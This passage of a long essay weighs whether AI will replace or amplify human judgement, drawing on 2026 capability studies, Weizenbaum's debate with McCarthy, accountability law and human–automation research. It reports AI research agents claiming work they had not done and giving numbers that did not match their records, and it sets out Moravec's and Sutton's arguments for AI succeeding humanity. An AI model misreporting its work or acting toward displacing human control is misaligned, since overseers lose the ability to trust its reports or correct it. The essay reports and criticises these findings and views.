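Some evidence on Brooks's side comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research there advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous AI work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use. So a company with some of the strongest machines available still pairs them with people. But nobody ran the same research without the people, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

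### Tasks with answers that can be checked

ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles released in March 2026, comes close to testing what Larson thought was missing. The player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and how to win from the effects of its moves. People can solve all of the games. The best model at the time of release scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

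In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the score to compare with other models'. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The gap means that a good deal depends on the harness, but an employer who wants to replace workers can use whichever one works better. Both scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that trained networks can't form a hypothesis and test it. Larson could still reply that a game has few rules and gives prompt feedback, unlike most of what people have to explain.

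Progress in mathematics has been about as fast. The top tier of FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score on this tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra had reached 97.6% and that Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning no longer hard enough to distinguish strong models. The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch revised the test in between to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

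Simon's prediction of an important theorem may also have come true, about sixty years late. Zvi reports in his November 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one newsletter's account of an extraordinary result. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the futility claim. Brooks could also cite it in support of his view, because a person and a machine are credited with the proof together.

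METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff give a model many tasks, record how long skilled people need for each, and find the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It could not be more exact because it considered figures above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

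METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including Astra, complete tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

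Such a horizon is a poor guide to how long a job one can safely hand over, because it allows for failure half the time and the tasks tend to be ones that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in such work grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Naam's data support the claim that machines do less at work than on tests, but not the claim that they have stopped improving.

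### Work that takes judgement

Some of METR's new tasks required people to judge the results. Models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference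 submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

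The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the AI reviews listed the fatal faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats when they should have started again. Dreyfus had said in 1965 that digital computers cannot tell the essential from the inessential. The agents failed in just that way, though they could do much that he had thought impossible.

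Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that a machine had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. Both models have since been overtaken, but a larger study with newer ones had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own work and the conditions a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that did not match its own records.

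Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misrepresentation in their agents' work. Lee and colleagues' stricter marking may explain part of the difference, since a single failed item was enough to fail their integrity check. Their marker, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents under test. It passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, far more often than any agent from another company. Lee and colleagues examined how reliable the marker was, but an outside judge would make that ranking more convincing. Favouritism can't explain why Astra failed its own papers on the full set of conditions.

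### Today's sceptics

The best-known sceptics of the 2020s mostly object to one method of building artificial minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves and can't plan by imagining the results of its actions. He wants to build machines that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. If he succeeds, a different kind of machine will displace human thinkers.

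The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data well but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones, and that they need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026, he disputed that Astra amounts to AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 scores weaken his argument about unfamiliar cases, but the rejected research papers show the kind of unreliability he describes.

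Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in The New Yorker in August 2025 that the large gains from making models bigger had tailed off. He thought companies were now tuning existing models for particular tasks, which raised test scores more than general usefulness. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against any expectation that capabilities would level off. His distinction between test scores and usefulness has held up better, and Naam's workplace data support it.

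### Which futility claims survive

Searle's claim about understanding still stands, and some version of Penrose's does too for those who accept its disputed premises. Neither implies that a machine will fail at any particular job. Dreyfus's claim about what digital computers can do has proved wrong for chess, go and ordinary language, and Larson's looks doubtful.

As of November 2026, systems that learn mainly from tasks with checkable answers fall short in judgement, such as choosing a question worth asking or recognizing that an approach has failed. The weaker claim that they will keep performing poorly there is still open. But the evidence on judgement covers only a few months, and Simon and Dreyfus both extrapolated from less than a decade of results. Simon expected a chess champion by 1967 because early programs had improved quickly, and Dreyfus thought the limit was near because they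 had then stalled.

If artificial minds had been impossible to build, people would have stayed in charge of difficult decisions permanently, whereas poor machine judgement keeps them in charge only until someone improves it, as in Licklider's interim.

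## The claim that replacing human judgement is wrong even if it works, from 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if machines learned to make them well. He came to this view after watching people confide in a program he had written, which had no judgement.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. The program searched each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", took the word between them, and replied "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it told the user to go on or returned to something she had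 mentioned earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some people sat at the terminal for hours, and others refused to let Weizenbaum record what they typed because they considered it private. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with the program. EMHIC Global quotes three psychiatrists who wrote in a medical journal in 1966 that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of therapy terminals in cities.

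The psychiatrists added that the human therapist, who would help to design and run the system, "would not be replaced". The system would amplify the therapist's work by letting one therapist reach hundreds of people. But it would also displace the therapist from the conversation, because each patient would be talking to a machine instead of a person.

### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. He used "deciding" to mean calculation, which a computer can in principle be programmed to do. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on a person's experience and values. John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He thought a computer might reach correct verdicts, but on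 grounds no human being should be willing to accept.

The book also contains a weaker claim, that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This claim would no longer apply if someone found out how. Only the stronger claim implies that replacing human judgement is wrong even if it works.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced nearly 300 pages to a short argument:

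1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted the first premise. An election treats every voter as an anonymous unit, and few people would want it otherwise. The conclusion also requires that human decision-makers understand the whole person, but a judge who sets bail after a hearing of a few minutes probably doesn't.

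### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy had a stake in the dispute. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had moved his own therapy project into McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. Colby was one of the three who had written about treating hundreds of patients an hour. McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in 1976, and he and Weizenbaum argued by email over drafts of the review.

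McCarthy's main complaint was that Weizenbaum condemned whole lines of research as "obscene" where he should have compared their costs and benefits. A short draft by McCarthy (1976) objected that the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, since both analyse living things as interacting parts. He doubted that Weizenbaum meant to be taken literally, and complained that extreme statements in the book kept running into later ones that contradicted them. (The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory.)

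Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having set any limit on machine intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a child, so its intelligence must remain alien to human intelligence in some human affairs. McCarthy pointed to people who are deaf and blind, whose view of the world ends up surprisingly similar to everyone else's. Their example shows that people can do without much of the usual sensory experience, but because they still have a body and an upbringing, it doesn't show that people could do without those.

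They disagreed most usefully about therapy. Weizenbaum observed that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did in the process. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as a mere object, and that machine therapy would spread an image of human beings that would greatly damage human culture. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality isn't a cure. He had no therapy program to defend and thought it was too early to work on one, but he asked whether it would be immoral to try to build one and test it for benefits and side effects, as doctors test a drug.

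Researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of this kind in 2025. They gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among the depressed users, symptoms fell by about half on average, clearly more than among those who waited. The results for symptoms support McCarthy's side, although a waiting list is a weak comparison and staff monitored the conversations. Users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. McCarthy could count that as a benefit, while Weizenbaum would have seen the same kind of attachment that troubled him in his secretary. Such a trial can't test his larger fear, about the culture, because the users and the people on the waiting list live in the same culture.

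McCarthy also asked how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding work that Weizenbaum would call obscene. Weizenbaum's book advised people to refuse work that an inner voice told them was wrong. Buchanan remarked that knowing a stranger has consulted his conscience does not make anyone feel much safer. The objection is fair, and answering it requires saying what the harm is and who suffers it. Weizenbaum and later writers have named at least four kinds of victim: the person judged, anyone with a complaint about the judgement, the person who used to do the judging, and the people the enterprise was supposed to serve.

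### What the person judged is owed

Many people feel that a defendant or a patient is owed the judgement of another human being. Since 2018, European data protection law has partly provided for this by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

The case against such a right begins in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as which patients would recover and which parolees would offend again. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one study. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and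 the experts in 6% to 16%.

Much of the difference comes from inconsistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 psychologists who had judged from test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. The formulas were more accurate than most of the psychologists they imitated. They gave the evidence roughly the same weights as the psychologists did, but applied those weights consistently to every patient.

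In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined the cases of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether to release or jail each of them before trial. The researchers trained an algorithm to use the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age to predict who would commit a crime if released, where "crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court. In a simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

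Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the simulation had to estimate it. To reduce the guesswork, Kleinberg and colleagues also ran a check that started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. The algorithm chose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and it still did better than those judges. But this was all done on past records, and no judge had to follow the algorithm.

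If the estimate is roughly right, refusing to use the algorithm also harms people. A man who spends months in jail because a judge misread him has a stronger complaint than a man whom a formula correctly released. Since Weizenbaum had already conceded that a machine might get the answer right, he would have to say that the jailed man should accept jail in order to have a human judge, and few defendants would agree.

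This argument works only if the machine's decisions are better, and they may not be. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants in one Florida county who had committed no recorded crime in the two years after they were scored. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants in this group as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online, who had no legal training and read a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

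Even when a formula is more accurate than a judge, the person being judged still has a claim to a hearing. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. A defendant may also know something the formula misses, such as that the record it used belongs to another man of the same name, and he needs somebody who will listen and can act on it. A court could meet this need with an appeal, without having a human judge decide every case. The claim to a hearing rests mainly on dignity, though a hearing also gives some protection against mistakes. But where formulas outperform judges, insisting on a human judge for its own sake makes the person being judged less safe.

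### Someone who can answer for the decision

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, holds that only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. It therefore concludes that human decision-makers must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that it must be possible to say who is accountable at each stage. The note quotes Pope Francis, who draws a distinction much like Weizenbaum's but swaps the terms, saying that machines choose among possibilities while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding".

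Courts can assign responsibility and give the victim a remedy even when no person made the decision. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

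But answering for a decision involves more than compensation. Someone who has lost his liberty also wants to know why, and wants somebody to be able to change the outcome. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score. He could not find out how the program had weighed the facts about him, because its maker treated this as a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, ruling that judges may look at such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

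That ruling helps only if the judge can tell when the score is wrong. Buchanan found a test for this in Weizenbaum's own book. A competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Buchanan added that any program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. Without this, the person in charge is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

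Of the four objections, this one has the most to do with safety. If people can no longer find out why a system acts as it does, or whose job it is to stop it, they are close to losing control of it. *Antiqua et nova* makes this connection when it notes that people may become less able to keep control as AI models become more capable of learning independently. But the objection doesn't require a person to make every decision. An inspector who understands the system, examines a sample of its decisions and has the power to shut it down can also be accountable for it, even though the machine has displaced everyone who used to decide individual cases.

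### Work worth doing

When a machine takes over diagnosis, the doctor may lose something even if her patients benefit. She has spent years learning a difficult and useful skill, and her work may be less fulfilling if she no longer uses it.

Much of the work that machines take over is no such loss. Licklider was glad to be rid of plotting graphs, and it would be odd to keep a clerk adding columns by hand because the work was thought to improve her character. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, even William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who rejects AGI outright, accepts technology that removes tedious chores so that people can do creative work.

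The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* insists that a person's worth does not depend on skills, achievements or the ability to work, and that an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else. If so, no machine can lower a person's worth by doing their job. The note warns that people who equate human intelligence with what AI does could begin to value one another by the work they can perform. This worry that people will misunderstand themselves is close to Weizenbaum's fear about the image of human beings.

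Pope Leo XIV has since taken up the subject in an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching. *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of industrial workers, and the date, 15 May, places AI in the church's long argument about labour.

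Even if displacement doesn't reduce a person's worth, it can leave her with less that is worth doing. How much she loses depends on why the activity mattered. People kept playing chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, because most of them play for the sake of the game, and the existence of a stronger machine doesn't spoil it. But the point of diagnosis is to find out what is wrong with the patient, so a doctor who insisted on doing it herself when a machine did it better would be putting her own satisfaction ahead of the patient's care. Displacement therefore threatens meaning most where the work was useful, which is also where the case for displacement is strongest. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), proposed that people could find their purpose in games instead, though that might satisfy a chess player more than a surgeon, whose work was useful to others.

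The objection is about meaning rather than safety, since even a perfectly obedient machine could take away all useful work. It gives people a reason to prefer amplification even if amplification is no safer.

### Tools, colleagues and the people they serve

The remaining objection is that replacement defeats its own purpose, since these machines were meant to benefit people who would then have no place. In one version, people lose political power once nobody needs their work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave another version in a 2019 essay on Wiener's legacy. He thought we should build intelligent tools and avoid building artificial colleagues.

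Dennett believed that conscious machines were possible in principle, so he was not making the futility claim. He argued that the world already has plenty of conscious agents and that artificial ones would be hard to trust. Human beings can make binding promises partly because they have one life and one reputation, and others can punish them. An agent that could restore itself from a copy would have little to fear from punishment, so its promises would mean little. Dennett also expected people to credit machines with more understanding than they have, and he wanted makers to leave out the humanlike touches that encourage this. He suggested that operators of such systems should need a licence, as pharmacists and crane drivers do. To get one, they would take a reversed Turing test, which the human judge would pass by finding the system's weaknesses.

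His point about promises is a good argument about safety, as far as it goes. Laws and contracts work on people who have something to lose, and it isn't obvious what would take their place for an agent that has nothing to lose. The licence turns Buchanan's idea of the competent manager into an examination. But avoiding artificial colleagues would not prevent displacement, since the program that replaced the accounting clerk was a tool with no personality.

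By 2023 Dennett was mainly worried about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human in conversation, and he wanted governments to punish their makers as they punish counterfeiters of money. *Antiqua et nova* also says that no one should misrepresent AI as a person. Weizenbaum's secretary, however, knew that ELIZA was a program because she had watched him work on it for months, so labelling it as one would have made little difference to her.

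Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, start, like Dennett, from the point that there is no shortage of humans. They examine four reasons for building a machine with human-level intelligence: to have company in the universe, to meet a challenge, to learn how human minds work, and to get unpleasant work done. They reject all four because a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. Curiosity doesn't justify creating such a being, just as boredom isn't a good reason to have a child. Building an artificial human worker, in their view, means building a slave. Their objection concerns harm to the machine, which Weizenbaum did not consider in any of his objections.

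Their alternative is AI that makes up for human weaknesses, but unlike Dennett, they want a colleague rather than a tool. It should be motivated to work in a team, know when to ask for help, and have a good idea of what its human partners are thinking. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument, because if having a psychology exposes a machine to suffering, such a colleague may be exposed to it too. They also object that aligning AI with human values makes it subservient to human wishes, including the wish for control. Anyone who worries about losing control will see that subservience as the purpose of alignment. Designs that respect the dignity of machines may therefore differ from designs that keep people safe, and Dennett's tools avoid this conflict only as long as they have no inner life.

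In *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, prefers the term "extended intelligence" for the intelligence of people and machines connected in a larger system. He describes his work as a manifesto against the idea of a singularity, in which AI overtakes and displaces humans. He calls that idea a religion, created mostly by people who became rich and powerful through their success with computers. Even if he is right about the believers, their motives are not evidence of whether machines will displace anyone. Engelbart had already treated people, tools and methods as one system, and such a system can become more intelligent while some of the people in it lose their jobs. Ito's proposal would have engineers aim to improve the whole system, which would protect a particular person only if they also considered what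 happens to her.

Dembski uses religious language more literally and calls AGI an idol, something lesser that people worship in place of something greater. He thinks the belief itself does the damage, because people who think AGI is possible come to regard human beings as machines. But he also argues that AGI is unattainable, and he sets aside the question of what would follow if it were built, calling it a mere possibility. His argument is therefore a version of the futility claim with a moral objection added. He objects to brain implants for the same reason, so his argument doesn't favour all amplification either.

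### Successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that AI ought to serve the people who now exist. He foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and welcomed it. In his view a person is a pattern that could continue in a machine, and the body that carries it doesn't matter. Machines that carried such patterns forward, or simply surpassed us, would be humanity's children, and parents don't usually count it as a failure when their children outdo them.

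The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* replies that Moravec makes the future attractive by describing it in terms of human goods such as longer life, greater knowledge and the return of the dead. Beings so different from us might not want any of these. A lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life, and would be frightened to find itself in one. Love and curiosity are human traits, so we can't count on the machines having them. The essay concludes that we have no grounds for calling the machines' world better than ours.

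Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has put the case more recently. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for succession to AI rather than resist it. He set out his reasoning in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No government or consensus speaks for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
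3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

He concluded that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed today's humans. People can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

The four steps support a prediction, and each is open to question. The last is the weakest, since the cleverest people don't generally hold the most power. Even if the prediction is right, that doesn't make the outcome good. The claim that it would be good rests on the comparison with children, but parents choose to have children and spend years bringing them up, while most people have no say in what AI companies build. The comparison also requires that the machines be able to enjoy what they inherit. If Searle is right that running a program isn't enough for a mind, humanity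 might hand the world over to machines that experience nothing.

Moravec and Sutton don't see human loss of control as a disaster in itself, so evidence that amplification keeps people in control would not persuade them to prefer it. They disagree with Weizenbaum about whose future matters. Sutton's conclusion also allows that the successors could include augmented humans, and ordinary people might have as little say under them as under machines.

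## What happens to people who work with capable machines, from 1983

Most organisations install a machine and keep a person to supervise it, rather than choosing between the two. They expect the person to stay competent and the pair to do better than either would alone. Researchers have tested both expectations, and each has failed often enough that nobody should take either for granted.

### What automation leaves to the operator

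In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its human operators more important but less able to do their jobs. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

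Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a novice. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do that.

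Watching the machine is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than she does. The operator can't check the decisions as the computer makes them, and her own judgement is a doubtful standard for accepting them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Wiener's factory owner also had difficulty keeping up with his machine, and Bainbridge added that the supervisor gets worse with time.

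Suppose a system gets 2% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors. In 10,000 cases the system makes 200 errors and she misses 80 of them, which is 0.8% of all cases. After some years of mostly approving correct answers, she catches only 40%. Now she misses 120 errors, or 1.2% of cases, which is half again as many even though the system is as accurate as before. To get back to 0.8% without retraining her, its makers would have to cut its error rate to about 1.3%.

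Automation can still be the better choice. If a person working alone would get 5% of cases wrong, the machine and its out-of-practice reviewer still do far better. Her lost skill matters most when the machine stops and she has to handle every case herself. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

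Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if the company rejects that idea. Neither remedy covers faults that nobody has thought of. If a failure can develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not acquire. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

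### Accepting the machine's word

A reviewer can also miss errors even when her skill is intact. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias. Students at a simple flight simulator watched a set of gauges and responded to certain readings. Some had a computer aid that announced when a response was due. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

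The aid missed a few real events. Students who had the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about two-thirds of the time. All of the students could read the gauges, but many of those with the aid had stopped checking them. These errors were not limited to students, since Mosier and her colleagues had found similar ones among airline pilots a year earlier.

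Training an operator to recover a lost skill isn't enough, because she also has to use it when the machine already seems to have the answer.

### Chess with a computer at one's elbow

Chess offered an early test of what a person adds to a strong machine. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had suggested mixed teams in 1993, and Garry Kasparov tried the idea in June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. He later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

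That match compared two assisted players, so it could not show whether a person improves on a machine playing alone. An online "freestyle" tournament in 2005 came closer to testing this, because it allowed any combination of people and computers. The entrants included grandmasters with computers and Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs, such as knowing which positions to examine more deeply, and concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess. One tournament is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but the result favoured Brooks, who had expected a champion with a good tool to beat a machine alone.

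Chess programs kept improving, and the best are now rated at least 600 points above any human. By the standard rating formula, a player 600 points weaker can expect 1/(1 + 10^(600/400)) of the points, or about 3%. A person who overrules such a program on a move is nearly always wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, people still decide which lines to explore and for how long. But most of these games end in draws at the top level, so the results give little evidence of what any player contributes.

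In chess, the human contribution shifted from choosing moves to managing the programs, and then shrank. Chess may exaggerate how quickly this happens. Its rules never change, both players see the whole position, and every game ends with a clear result, so programmers could improve their machines through millions of practice games. But an engineer or a doctor often knows something about a case that nobody has told the machine.

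### Two ways to score a team

Whether a team of a person and a machine succeeds depends on the baseline. Comparing the team's score with the person's score alone shows how much the machine helps the person. Comparing it with the higher of the two individual scores shows whether there is complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either would alone. If the person scores 70 alone, the machine 80 and the team 76, the person gains 6 points from the machine's help, but the team scores 4 points less than the machine alone.

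The 6 points should matter to a hospital that must have a doctor make the decision, but an employer who wants only the best results should look at the 4 points and leave the person out. Neither measure includes the value of having somebody who can refuse, so a society that wants that protection might accept losing 4 points to keep it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both measures to experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, which yielded 370 comparisons. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone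 by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time in each experiment. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes it made. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, people are least useful as supervisors on tasks the machine already does better than they do, and the number of such tasks is growing.

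The kind of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when they chose among given options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although there were too few creation experiments to rule out a gain of zero. Having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no clear difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did what they were better at.

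These figures are partly out of date, since most of the experiments used systems weaker than today's language models. They also leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine could do alone. Engelbart expected the greatest gains from those tasks, so we can't tell from the collection whether he was right.

Two later studies used language models. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain what illness might explain a set of symptoms and what to do about it. Language models working alone named a relevant illness in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, and did no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose.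 The people consulting models often left out symptoms, or did not pick the right illness from the several the model had mentioned.

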